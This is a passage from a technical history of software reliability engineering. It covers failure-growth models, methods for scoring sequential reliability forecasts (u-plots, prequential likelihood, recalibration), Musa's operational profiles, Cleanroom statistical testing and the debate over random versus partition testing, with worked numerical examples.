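| Jelinski-Moranda | all equal | fixed |
| Goel-Okumoto | all equal | random, with a Poisson distribution |
| Littlewood | random draws from a gamma distribution | fixed |
| Musa-Okumoto | roughly geometric, with random variation | infinite |
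| Duane and Crow's power law | falling as a power of rank, for example 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | infinite |

Adams had also reported evidence for the last pattern. Phillips, a colleague at IBM, found that the number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate. A geometric pattern and a power law predict very different results from further testing. Suppose testing has exposed ten faults. If each rate is a third of the one before, ten times as much testing should expose about two more. Under the power law in the table, the expected number of failures grows with the square root of time, so the same testing should expose about 22 more.

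The models in the table also have no sharp boundaries between them. Miller combined them into a family with three parameters and suggested treating them as a single model called "J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C". Littlewood and Verrall's model lies outside the family because it assumes that the gaps between failures are independent. Miller notes that with three or more unequal faults the gaps must be dependent, as they were in the NASA experiments.

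Perfect repair and independent faults are still assumptions. Migneault, who ran software experiments at NASA, saw programs in which two faults together caused more failures than the sum of what each caused alone. But Migneault also successfully predicted new faults with geometric rates, and Miller thought the assumptions could be reasonable approximations.

### What a single debugging run cannot show

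An ordinary project debugs its program only once, so it produces a single record of failures. Miller asked which models can be distinguished using one such record. His clearest result is that one record is not enough to distinguish pairs like Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto, which differ only in whether the number of faults is fixed or random.

Take Lyu's record of 24 failures in 72 hours, and suppose that in both models a fault has the same rate, φ. Given that 24 failures occurred by hour 72, both models imply the same thing about when they occurred: the times behave like 24 independent draws from the distribution

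G(t) = (1 − e^(−φt)) / (1 − e^(−72φ))

sorted into order. Neither the number of faults in Jelinski and Moranda's model nor its average in Goel and Okumoto's appears in this formula, so the times can't favour one model over the other. The only other evidence is the count of 24. A single count can't reveal whether it came from a program with a fixed but unknown number of faults or from a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean. Miller concluded that no statistical test can separate the two models on one record. The result doesn't depend on the length of the record, and it applies to any pair of models related in this way. It fails only if the tester knows something else, such as an upper limit on the number of faults. Miller credits Langberg and Singpurwalla with first noticing the underlying mathematical fact in reliability growth models.

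But the two models gave different estimates of the current failure intensity when fitted to Lyu's record, and the record cannot show which is better.

Miller made a weaker claim about whether data can distinguish fault rates that follow an exact pattern, such as a perfect geometric sequence, from rates that vary randomly around it. Exact rates make the failure counts vary slightly less, so in principle a test might detect the difference. But Miller thought it would have little power with a moderately large number of faults, and he admitted that his argument was "not as airtight as one might wish". He recommended concentrating on the average curve M(t), because different curves can in principle produce visibly different data, though in practice neighbouring curves in his family often do not. He warned that Musa and Okumoto's model, which assumes infinitely many faults, might fit data from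 a program with finitely many faults better than the correct model does.

Debugging one program many times measures the rate of each fault to any desired accuracy, which is how Nagel and Skrivan could reject equal rates. But it doesn't show whether the number of faults was fixed or random when the programmer wrote the code, because every run starts with the same faults. Answering that would require many programs written independently from the same specification. Miller considered this unrealistic, and programmers differ too much for their programs to count as repeated draws from one simple distribution. The NASA experiments had only a few programs for each specification.

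### Two curves through the same failures

The more practical problem is that quite different curves can also fit the same record. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, gave an example with two models of the expected number of failures by time t:

M(t) = t/2

M(t) = 47 · log₂(0.01t + 1)

The straight line describes a program that repairs do not improve at all, with a constant intensity of 0.5. Miller's general model approaches this case as the faults become very numerous and each becomes very rare. The other curve is a case of Musa and Okumoto's model, in which the intensity falls from 0.68 at the start to 0.34 at time 100. The two models predict the following numbers of failures:

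| Time | Straight line | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 47 |
| 200 | 100 | 74.5 |
| 500 | 250 | 121.5 |

Miller plotted both models against a record of failures up to time 100. Over that period, they never differ by more than three failures. If failures follow a Poisson process with an average of 50, the count typically varies by about seven either way, so random variation hides the difference. Miller judged that both models would probably pass a test of fit. But over the next 100 units of time, the line predicts 50 more failures and the curve about 27.

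Miller had generated the failures himself from the straight line. A manager who trusted the curve would have expected the program to improve, and would have seen nearly twice as many failures as planned. The individual failure times help very little, because a record like this would typically make the true line only about three times as likely as the curve. Testing until time 200 would separate the models most directly, but the manager wanted to forecast that period in advance.

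Assuming less about the shape of the curve avoids choosing the wrong formula, but it leaves a wide range of forecasts. In the general model, the intensity must keep falling, but more and more slowly. Ariela Sofer and Miller, in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), worked out the highest and lowest forecasts that such conditions allow. Under these two conditions alone, the intensity can at most stay at its current level, and it can fall no faster than a straight line at its present slope. Applied to the logarithmic curve at time 100, these limits allow between 25 and 34 further failures by time 200, and between 34 and 305 by time 1,000. The true figure for time 200 is 50, which falls outside the range because the curve already gives the wrong intensity at time 100.

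A good fit therefore doesn't justify extrapolation unless something outside the record rules out the other models that fit. In *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics*, his final report to NASA on his work up to 1987, Miller called it unreasonable to expect accurate predictions of reliability growth very far into the future. In his 1988 paper, he accepted that the models had worked at moderate levels of reliability, where even a model with false assumptions can give a useful approximation, but he doubted that such methods could establish the extremely low failure rates required in aircraft.

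The missing information might come from other programs. Miller hoped that enough experiments and field records would show that each type of software has a characteristic pattern of fault rates. A geometric pattern, the obvious candidate, can't hold for all software. If one module has fault rates of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and another has rates of 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, the system that contains both has rates of 1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/10 and so on, which is not geometric. Nagel and colleagues used the data from their repeated runs to try to forecast the failure rate after just one more repair. A cautious upper limit held in all 14 cases they checked. A rough estimate, from a model in which each repair multiplies the failure rate by some factor, fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured rate only 53 per cent of the time.

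## Putting the predictions to the test, 1983 to 1996

A model can fit past failures closely and still forecast badly, as Miller's two curves show. Yet papers in the 1970s almost always proposed a new model and checked how well it fitted a small set of data, according to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025). In 1983 Keiller, Littlewood, Miller and Sofer argued that users care only about how good the predictions are, and they compared several models and estimation methods on that basis. On real failure records, some predictions were quite good and others were extremely poor, notably those from the Jelinski-Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood.

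Such a comparison needs a one-step-ahead test, in which a model predicts each observation from only the earlier ones. For example, an assessor fits the model to the first 35 gaps between failures, predicts the 36th, looks up the actual gap, then refits the model to all 36 and predicts the 37th. At the end of the record, the assessor has a long list of forecasts paired with outcomes, and no forecast was made using the outcome it is compared with. An ordinary test of fit evaluates the curve on the same gaps used to fit it.

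The test evaluates what Abdel-Ghaly calls a prediction system, which consists of a model, a method of estimating its unknowns and a procedure for turning the estimates into forecasts. Any of the three can ruin the forecasts, and they are hard to check separately, so it is simpler to score the forecasts themselves. The estimation method, for instance, is hard to check because the usual theory for judging estimates requires a sample that can grow without limit, and a program with N faults can supply only N failures.

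### The u-plot

Each forecast is a probability distribution for the time to the next failure, but the assessor sees only one outcome from it before the program changes and the distribution changes too. A single gap of 2 hours is only weak evidence against a predicted mean of 18. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, presented tools for judging a series of forecasts against the observed outcomes, and Abdel-Ghaly's thesis of the same year describes them in detail.

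The u-plot puts all the outcomes on a common scale. If F_i(t) is the predicted probability that the i-th gap will last no longer than t, and the gap turns out to be t_i, the assessor calculates

u_i = F_i(t_i)

A u of 0.9 means that the model gave a 90 per cent probability to a gap no longer than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are correct, the u values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. This holds whatever the shape of each forecast, so the assessor can pool forecasts made at different stages of testing.

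Suppose a model predicts six gaps between failures, one after another, using an exponential distribution for each. If the predicted mean is m hours and the observed gap is t hours, then u = 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Prediction | Predicted mean gap (hours) | Actual gap (hours) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 0.36 |
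| 6 | 25 | 10 | 0.33 |

To draw the plot, the assessor sorts the u values (0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.36, 0.45 and 0.70) and draws a staircase that climbs by one sixth at each value. Correct forecasts would keep the staircase close to the diagonal line from 0 to 1. Here it runs above the diagonal, because five of the six values are below 0.5. The failures came sooner than the model predicted, so the model is too optimistic. A staircase below the diagonal would mean the model is too pessimistic.

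The Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the diagonal, measures the size of the error. At u = 0.45 the staircase has reached five sixths, or 0.83, so the distance is 0.38. With only six predictions, correct forecasts would produce a distance at least this large more than one time in five, so this result is weak evidence that the forecasts are wrong. If a hundred predictions gave the same distance, chance would not be a credible explanation.

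### The y-plot and the prequential likelihood

The u-plot ignores the order of the predictions. A model that is too optimistic early in testing and too pessimistic later can produce an even spread of u values, because the two errors cancel. The y-plot looks for such a trend by transforming each u again:

x_i = −ln(1 − u_i)

For exponential forecasts, x is the actual gap divided by the predicted mean. Correct forecasts give x values that average 1 at every stage, so their running total climbs steadily. The assessor divides the running total by its final value and compares the result with a straight line. In the example, the x values are 0.60, 0.25, 1.20, 0.11, 0.45 and 0.40. The first three average 0.68 and the last three 0.32, which suggests, on very little data, that the forecasts are becoming more overoptimistic.

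A forecaster can pass both tests and still not be useful. Miller showed this with a deliberately crude method that estimates the mean of the next gap from the last one or two gaps. Its forecasts fluctuate wildly, but they are too high about as often as they are too low. Abdel-Ghaly called its predictions worthless, even though its u-plot distance (0.078) and y-plot distance (0.069) on System 1 in Musa's collection were both better than those of the Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood-Verrall models.

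The third tool exposes such forecasts. Before each failure, a model assigns a probability density f_i(t) to every possible length of the next gap. The assessor looks up the density at the length that occurred and multiplies these values over the whole record:

PL = Π f_i(t_i)

The statistician Dawid called this product the prequential likelihood because it scores predictions made in sequence. It is low if the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, since the outcomes then fall where the model gave them little probability. It is low for the same reason if the forecasts fluctuate while the program's reliability changes smoothly, or stay smooth while the reliability jumps. The value means little on its own, so the assessor divides one model's product by another's. If this ratio keeps growing as failures accumulate, the evidence discredits the second model.

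Suppose a rival to the model in the table had predicted a mean gap of 9 hours every time, which amounts to predicting no improvement. For the first gap, of 6 hours, the rival's density is 0.0570 and the original model's is 0.0549, a ratio of 1.04. The other five ratios are 1.23, 0.75, 1.79, 1.28 and 1.36, and only the 0.75, for the 18-hour gap, favors the original model. The product of all six is about 3, so the data favor the rival by about 3 to 1.

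When Abdel-Ghaly applied the ratio to System 1, Miller's crude method soon fell behind. By the 95th failure, the Jelinski-Moranda model led it by a factor of about 5 million, and the Littlewood-Verrall model led it by a factor of about 570,000.

### Different programs, different winners

Abdel-Ghaly assessed ten prediction systems, using 18 records of gaps between failures and 11 records of failure counts. The table gives results for six of the ten systems on two of the records. The models predicted the last 101 of the 136 failures in the System 1 record and the last 56 of the 86 in the B10 record. The Weibull model resembles Jelinski and Moranda's but gives each fault a more flexible distribution of waiting times. The "deficit" columns give the leading model's prequential likelihood divided by each model's own.

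| Model | System 1: u-plot distance | System 1: deficit | B10: u-plot distance | B10: deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.190 | 7,300 | 0.121 | 2.4 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.153 | 1,300 | 0.271 | 4,900 |
| Duane | 0.159 | 50 | 0.209 | 11 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.144 | 33 | 0.168 | 1.2 |
| Weibull | 0.075 | 5.1 | 0.100 | 4.6 |
| Littlewood | 0.081 | leader | 0.130 | leader |

On System 1, the Jelinski-Moranda model was far too optimistic. After 100 failures, it estimated that the program had started with 106 faults, which implied an average wait of about 2,500 seconds for the next failure. The next four failures came after 30, 143, 108 and 0 seconds, and the program failed 36 more times in total, not the 6 the model predicted. On B10, the same model's u-plot showed no significant error, and its deficit of 2.4 is too small to matter.

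The Goel-Okumoto model predicted badly on both records. It was too optimistic on System 1 and too pessimistic on B10. A user who adjusted the B10 forecasts to correct for the optimism seen on System 1 would have made them worse.

Littlewood's model, which lets fault rates vary, led on both records. However, its lead over the Littlewood-Verrall model on B10 was negligible, and Abdel-Ghaly notes that the fitting routine did not finish normally for either model on that record. Littlewood also supervised the thesis, which is a reason to repeat the comparison elsewhere. Because accuracy varied from one record to the next, Abdel-Ghaly concluded that users could not trust any one model to be useful everywhere. The 1986 paper therefore helps users choose the most suitable model for each application.

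Miller had shown that no statistical test on a single record can tell the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models apart, yet their forecasts performed differently. On B10, the Jelinski-Moranda forecasts beat the Goel-Okumoto forecasts by about 2,100 to 1, while on System 1 they lost by 5.5 to 1. These ratios compare only the forecasts each model produces when fitted by maximum likelihood, so a large ratio is a good reason to prefer one set of forecasts, but it can't show which model is true.

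Projects that keep only failure counts can make a similar check. Abdel-Ghaly grouped the System 1 failures into periods of 1,000 or 2,000 seconds and predicted the count in each of the last 42 periods from the earlier ones. He then divided each squared error by the predicted count and added up the results. Correct forecasts should give a total of around 42. The total was 36 for the Littlewood-Verrall model and 109 for the Jelinski-Moranda model.

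### Recalibration

If a model keeps making the same kind of error on a program, a user can correct for it. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, showed how to do this with the u-plot, which records how often outcomes have fallen at or below each percentile of the model's predictions. In the six-prediction example, five of the six gaps were at or below the model's 45th percentile, so "45 per cent" from this model has meant something closer to 75 or 80 per cent.

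To apply the correction, the user turns the staircase into a continuous line G_i that runs from 0 to 1, and passes the new forecast through it:

F*_i(t) = G_i(F_i(t))

In the example, the user can draw G through the six sorted u values at heights of 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7. Suppose the model now predicts a mean gap of 28 hours, which gives a 50 per cent probability of failure within 19.4 hours. At 0.5 on the horizontal axis, G has a height of 0.74, so the corrected probability of failure within 19.4 hours is 74 per cent. The corrected median, the time by which the program has an even chance of failing, is 11.9 hours. After the seventh failure, the user adds another u value, redraws G and corrects the eighth forecast.

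Brocklehurst and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where the true distribution is known, and obtained better predictions. They also pointed out that users can check for this improvement themselves, because the corrected forecasts use only earlier outcomes. A user can score them with the same three tools and keep them only if they score better than the originals.

A model with steady predictions and a consistent error is the best candidate for recalibration. On System 1, the Littlewood-Verrall model's predicted median changed by an average of 3 per cent from one failure to the next, against nearly 10 per cent for the Jelinski-Moranda model, but its predictions were too pessimistic. Abdel-Ghaly suggested that recalibrating the Littlewood-Verrall model might produce a better predictor than any of the ten in the study.

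Recalibration fails when a model's error changes, as it did for the Jelinski-Moranda model on System 1. Up to the 90th failure, 24 of the model's 55 predictions had u values above 0.5, close to the half expected from correct forecasts. Only 10 of the 46 later predictions did. A user who recalibrated at the 90th failure would have found little optimism to correct, just before the predictions became much more optimistic.

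The correction also doesn't help forecasts that are erratic but balanced. Miller's crude method already has a u-plot near the diagonal, so G changes its forecasts very little and leaves them just as erratic. The Jelinski-Moranda model sometimes forecasts that the program will never fail again. No correction can fix this, because G maps zero to zero and the corrected forecast also rules out another failure.

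In *Software Reliability Prediction*, Brocklehurst (1995) combined these methods into a routine: run several models on each program, recalibrate them all, and let a "meta-predictor" choose automatically among the results. The models could be few and simple, including some that assume no particular formula for how reliability improves. Brocklehurst expected the automatic choice to be about as accurate as the best single predictor the user could have picked. The user would not need to know the right model in advance, but accuracy would still be limited by the available predictors.

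### The dispute over data

The evidence was still unsettled in February 2025, when Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, started a disagreement on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Jones (2025) wrote that he had read many papers on reliability models and found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. He wondered whether researchers avoided the comparison because the results were not very good.

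Littlewood (2025) replied the same day that he and his colleagues had published ways of making exactly this comparison about forty years earlier. He had stopped working on growth models long ago because the field had become "a cottage industry producing new models with small tweaks" and the gains in accuracy were very minor. He wrote that users could often check accuracy themselves by applying several existing models along with the u-plot and the prequential likelihood. He agreed with Jones that there was still too little published data.

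Jones accepted that he might need to reread the papers, but he was not persuaded. He replied that researchers needed larger data sets to validate the u-plot, which he called "an idea in waiting". He had looked at the plots of predictions in a handbook chapter that Littlewood recommended, and thought that failures in that program had not stabilized enough for any forecast to be accurate. Two months earlier, *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on his blog Shape of Code, had argued more broadly that there was too little data to be confident that any model consistently predicts better than the others. Nearly all the data behind the models came from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers routinely fitted slightly modified models to a few tiny data sets.

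Part of Jones's objection is mistaken. Correct forecasts produce evenly spread u values as a matter of mathematics, so no data are needed to confirm it. Littlewood is also right that a user can discover from a single long record that a model has been forecasting badly, regardless of how well it forecast on other people's programs.

Jones has the stronger case, however, on whether a model that has forecast well so far will continue to do so. On System 1, the Jelinski-Moranda model led the Littlewood-Verrall model by 6.5 to 1 at the 95th failure. Ten failures later it was behind by 11 to 1, and after another ten by more than 500 to 1. A user who chose by the ratio at the 95th failure would have picked the model that then forecast worse. Only a large collection of records could show how often this happens, and neither man thought one existed.

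Short records also make the check less likely to detect prediction errors. With 101 predictions, a u-plot distance above about 0.135 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the Jelinski-Moranda model's 0.190 on System 1 is clearly significant. With 25 predictions, the threshold is about 0.26, and the same distance would not be significant. Many projects have no more than a few dozen failures in testing, and some of those are needed to fit the model before any forecasts can be scored.

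Even a long record of good forecast scores applies only to the conditions under which the failures were recorded. A one-step-ahead test can't reveal a mismatch between testing and real use, because the failures used to make the forecasts and those used to score them come from the same testing.

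## Testing software as it will be used, 1987 to 2000

Testers who exercise a program differently from its users can measure its failure intensity carefully and still get a figure that applies to nobody. Suppose a program offers two operations. Operation A fails once in 10,000 calls and operation B once in 100. If 90 per cent of a user's calls go to A and 10 per cent to B, the probability that a call fails is

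0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1.1 failures per 1,000 calls. A user who divides calls equally between A and B sees about 5 per 1,000:

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505

Failure intensity per hour also depends on how heavily people use the program. If the 90/10 user makes 2,000 calls an hour and the 50/50 user makes 200, the first sees about 2.2 failures an hour and the second about 1.0. Littlewood and Strigini add that an application's reliability depends strongly on what other software runs on the same computer. A failure intensity therefore describes a program together with its use and the conditions in which it runs.

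Repairs also benefit these users unequally, as they did the bookshop and the furniture dealer. If programmers improve B until it fails as rarely as A, the failure intensity drops by a factor of 11 for the 90/10 user and by a factor of 50 for the 50/50 user, so no constant correction could convert one user's growth curve into the other's.

### Building an operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave developers a systematic way to estimate how people will use a system. The procedure works down from customers to operations. In this example, a firm sells an office telephone system, and the figures are invented:

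1. **Customer profile.** The developers group customers who will use the system in similar ways. Businesses account for 70 per cent of use and hospitals for 30 per cent.
2. **User profile.** They list the types of user within each group. Administrators account for 5 per cent of use in businesses and 2 per cent in hospitals, so their overall share is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.041.
3. **System-mode profile.** They separate conditions in which the pattern of use differs, such as normal traffic and overload, and estimate how often each occurs. For simplicity, the administrators here work only in normal traffic.
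4. **Functional profile.** They list the tasks that users want done. Adding an extension makes up 40 per cent of the administrators' work, or 0.0164 of all use.
5. **Operational profile.** They match these tasks to the operations that the finished program performs. If it has separate operations for adding internal and external extensions, and administrators add three internal ones for each external one, the probabilities are 0.0123 and 0.0041.

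Musa later taught a version that begins by identifying who or what starts each operation. The slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) lists users, external systems and the system itself. Musa's running example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers enter forwarding numbers, the telephone network delivers the calls, and the service audits its own database. In slides from the same year, Musa (1999) assigns a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call for a subscriber without a pager.

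The business side of a company often has figures on how frequently each operation will occur, according to Musa in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. Developers often worry that they can't find these figures, but they don't look there. The figures may come from an earlier release or, for a new product, from the business case, which must include an estimate of use to show a profit.

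Strigini and Littlewood cite Musa's estimate that the work takes about two person-months for an average project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and a schedule of 18 months. That is roughly 1 per cent of the developers' time.

### Choosing tests and deciding when to release

Testers use the profile to divide their effort. Fax calls made up 17 per cent of Fone Follower's operations, so they received 85 of its 500 test cases. Within an operation, Musa groups inputs that the program should process in the same way, such as all forwarding numbers in the local calling area. The tester chooses among these groups with equal probability. The software that runs the tests then calls operations at random times and in the proportions given by the profile, with adjustments for critical operations and for code reused from earlier releases.

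Choosing the groups with equal probability makes the tests less representative of real use. If 90 per cent of forwarded faxes go to local numbers and the tester has two groups, local and long-distance, half of the fax tests will be long-distance instead of a tenth. Each operation still gets the right share of tests, but the failure rate measured within the fax operation may be wrong.

The decision to release depends on a failure intensity objective, which the developers set from users' needs. Suppose users will accept 100 failures per million calls and the developers expect the hardware and bought-in software to cause 40 of them, which leaves 60 for the new software. During testing, the team uses a growth model to estimate the new software's current failure intensity and tracks the ratio of this estimate to the objective. Musa advises considering release when the ratio reaches 0.5, provided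 that the essential documentation is complete and programmers have removed the faults behind any severe failures. The software would then meet its objective even if its true failure intensity were twice the estimate. If the deadline is close and the ratio is still well above 0.5, the team can postpone some features, change the objectives or work longer hours.

For software that a customer will simply accept or reject, Musa uses a chart that shows after each failure whether to accept, reject or continue testing. A standard sequential test gives its boundaries. Suppose the objective λ₀ is 100 failures per million calls, the test has to distinguish this from twice that rate, and both sides tolerate a 10 per cent risk of a wrong decision. After t calls and n failures, the customer accepts the software if

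λ₀t ≥ 2.20 + 0.69n

which takes 22,000 calls with no failures, or about 43,000 with three.

The best-known results come from AT&T's International Definity, a telephone switching system for businesses. Musa reported that, compared with the previous major release, customer-reported problems and maintenance costs fell by a factor of ten, system testing took half as long, and introducing the new product took 30 per cent less time. About 20 per cent of the operations accounted for 90 per cent of use, so testing them first improved reliability quickly.

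These figures need some caution, partly because Musa worked at AT&T Bell Labs and later sold courses and consulting on the method. The project also adopted other quality techniques at the same time, so comparing two releases can't isolate the effect of the profile. In his StickyMinds article, Musa cites a 1997 survey in which half of Microsoft's development groups used software reliability engineering. He lists benefits from it, such as better test coverage and useful criteria for release, but no measured fall in failures.

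### Statistical testing in Cleanroom

IBM's Cleanroom method went further and tested software only on inputs chosen at random to reflect expected use. Programmers checked their code against a formal specification by mathematical argument, without running it, and a separate team then ran it for the first time. Cleanroom separated the people who measured reliability from those who removed faults, as Littlewood had wanted. It also gave the testers a complete record of the program's failures, because nobody had debugged it beforehand.

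In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger claimed that developers could deliver certified reliability statistics with their software. To generate realistic tests, Mills (1993) treated use as a Markov process, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. For instance, a caller who hears an engaged tone might redial with probability 0.6 and hang up with probability 0.4. A computer can follow these probabilities from state to state to produce as many different sessions as the testers need.

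*Cleanroom certification model*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes the other part of the method, which estimates the mean time to failure at release from the times recorded in testing. Currit, Dyer and Mills published the model in 1986 in *Certifying the Reliability of Software*. They assumed that each repair multiplies the mean time to failure by the same factor, so that after k repairs it is

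M_k = A · B^k

where A is the mean time at the start and B is the average improvement per repair. This is the same geometric pattern that Nagel and Skrivan had found in their repeated debugging runs. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln M_k = ln A + k · ln B, which the testers can fit by least squares.

Suppose the first five gaps between failures are 5, 4, 14, 10 and 30 hours. The line through their logarithms has a slope of 0.45, so B is about 1.57. The line has to be raised by 0.58, because the average logarithm of exponentially distributed gaps is that far below the logarithm of their mean. A is then 7.0 hours, and the estimate after the fifth repair is 66 hours. Even if the model is right, five gaps leave a standard error of almost a factor of four in either direction, or roughly 17 to 250 hours, so a certificate that gave only the 66 hours would be misleading.

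The evidence on Cleanroom as a whole was encouraging but limited. Strigini and Littlewood describe a comparison at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center between Cleanroom, a traditional method and a hybrid of the two, with only two projects for each. Cleanroom and the hybrid roughly halved testing effort. Defect density at acceptance was similar for Cleanroom and the traditional method, and lower for the hybrid. Cleanroom changes how people write programs as well as how they test them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the random testing contributed.

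### Does random testing waste effort?

Many testers thought random testing was a poor way to find faults. Glenford Myers had argued this in a well-known 1979 textbook, and it seems obvious that an expert who knows where programmers go wrong should choose better tests than a random number generator.

Hamlet and Taylor examined a common form of directed testing in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tests every class. They found that this usually gives little advantage over random testing. To see why, take a program that fails on 1 per cent of its inputs in use, and compare 100 random tests with ten tests in each of ten equally common classes:

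| Where the failing inputs lie | Chance that random tests find a failure | Chance that partition tests find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all ten classes | 63% | 63% |
| All in one class, where they make up a tenth of the inputs | 63% | 65% |

Partition testing has a large advantage only if the tester draws the classes narrowly around likely mistakes. If the failing 1 per cent of inputs form their own class, a single test in that class is certain to fail. Hamlet and Taylor found partition testing most valuable when testers base the classes on the faults they expect, as a tester does by trying the boundary weights in the parcel program. But when all the tests pass, partition testing as people usually practise it gives little reason for confidence in the program.

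A simple model shows why Frankl and colleagues, who judged testing by the reliability of the repaired program, found neither approach better in general. Suppose fault i causes a failure with probability q_i in each use, and each test has a probability d_i of exposing it. If the faults are independent and programmers repair each one they find, the expected failure probability after n tests is

Σ q_i · (1 − d_i)^n

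In operational testing, d_i equals q_i. In directed testing, d_i depends on the tester's skill and may have nothing to do with q_i.

A hypothetical program has one frequent fault, which causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and 50 rare faults, which each cause a failure once in a million uses. Each directed test has a 2 per cent chance of exposing each rare fault and no chance of exposing the frequent one. After 1,000 directed tests, the programmers will almost certainly have repaired all 50 rare faults, but the failure probability will only have fallen from 0.00105 to 0.001. A thousand operational tests would find fewer than one fault on average, yet they would reduce the expected failure probability to 0.00042. But if each directed test also had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the frequent fault, directed testing would do much better, reducing the expected failure probability to about 4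 in 100 million.

Strigini and Littlewood wanted more evidence on how statistical testing compares with other ways to improve a program, and they did not claim that it is always better.

### Using directed tests to estimate reliability

Directed tests can still contribute to a reliability estimate if the tester reweights them by importance sampling. Zhao, who mentions the technique, wants assessors of language models to work from operational profiles too. If P(x) is the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in testing, each result gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimate from n tests is then

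p = (1/n) · Σ (P(x)/Q(x)) · F(x)

where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the tests.

Suppose a tester makes 5,000 calls to each of the two operations in the opening example and sees 1 failure of A and 50 of B. For the 50/50 user, both weights are 1, and the estimate is 51/10,000, or 5.1 failures per 1,000 calls. For the 90/10 user, A has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the estimate is (1 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/10,000, or about 1.2 per 1,000. The same test results could be reweighted for a third user, given that user's profile.

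The method works only if the profile is right. If the supposed 90/10 user actually sends 30 per cent of calls to B, the true figure is 3.1 per 1,000, more than two and a half times the estimate, and the test results would not reveal the error. The tests must also include every kind of input that can cause failures in use, because weighting cannot correct for missing results. The formula also cannot use hand-picked tests, because they have no known Q(x).

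Strigini and Littlewood therefore advise leaving such tests out of reliability calculations. As a cautious alternative, they suggest adding only the hand-picked tests that fail. In the parcel example, 2,000 random tests produced 10 failures and 12 boundary tests produced 3. Adding those 3 gives 13 failures in 2,003 tests, or 0.0065 failures per test instead of 0.005. The higher estimate helps guard against small errors in the profile.

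Most growth models use the times between failures, which mean little if an expert is choosing the tests. *A Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing* (Mitchell and Zeil, 1996) instead uses the rate at which each fault would cause failures in normal use, however testers had found it. A tester might, for example, run the old version of the program on 10,000 representative inputs and find that a fault exposed by a boundary test causes 12 failures, a rate of 0.0012. The model ranks the rates by size and uses the pattern to estimate how much unreliability remains.

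This lets a project start with representative tests, while failures are frequent, and switch to directed tests when the representative ones rarely find anything new. The project still needs a profile, because how often each fault causes a failure depends on how people use the program. The forecast also still assumes that undiscovered faults continue the pattern of those already found.

### When the profile is unknown or changes

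New products are the hardest case, since nobody has used them yet. Strigini and Littlewood write that engineers who know a chemical plant or a spacecraft can often predict what inputs its control software will receive. But they say predictions about information systems are often wrong, because people use new functions in ways the designers did not foresee.

A developer may know how often each input value occurs without knowing which combinations occur. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a hospital where 45 per cent of patients are male and 10 per cent of all patients are pregnant. If a test generator treated sex and pregnancy as independent, 4.5 per cent of the patients it generated would be pregnant men.

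Musa held that a profile with errors is still far better than none. That is reasonable for deciding what to test most, because even rough figures help testers focus on the operations people use most. It is harder to defend for estimating a failure probability. Strigini and Littlewood note that errors in the profile could in theory make an estimate wrong by any amount. Some authors claimed that realistic errors do little harm, but testers lacked the experience to know in advance which approximations were safe.

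A routine that recovers data after a disk failure might run once in a million operations, so 500 tests chosen by the profile would almost certainly miss it, although a failure in it could be much worse than a dropped call. Musa proposed testing critical operations more often than their use would justify. Strigini and Littlewood recommend setting a separate, stricter requirement for such functions and working out how much testing is needed to meet it. In both cases, testers need to reweight the extra tests before counting them towards the overall failure rate.

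Some dangerous faults are not rare, though. Strigini and Littlewood cite the synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. It had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission, so 300 realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

Use also changes after release. A new feature brings its own inputs and can alter how often people use existing features. If the failure rates of the individual operations still hold, the assessor can recalculate with the new proportions. But when people start using an operation differently, its old failure rate may no longer apply, and the assessor has to test again.

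A profile of the "average user" has a similar weakness. Averaging the 90/10 and 50/50 users gives a 70/30 mix and a failure rate of 3.1 per 1,000 calls, which is nearly three times the 90/10 user's rate and about 60 per cent of the 50/50 user's. Strigini and Littlewood suggest separate profiles where users differ this much. They also advise developers to record actual use after release and compare it with the profile used in testing.

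### Judging whether an output is correct

All these methods assume that a person or program, called an oracle, can tell whether each test has passed. Directed testing may need only a few dozen correct answers, which testers can work out by hand. Statistical testing can need answers for many thousands of randomly chosen tests, so it usually depends on an automatic oracle.

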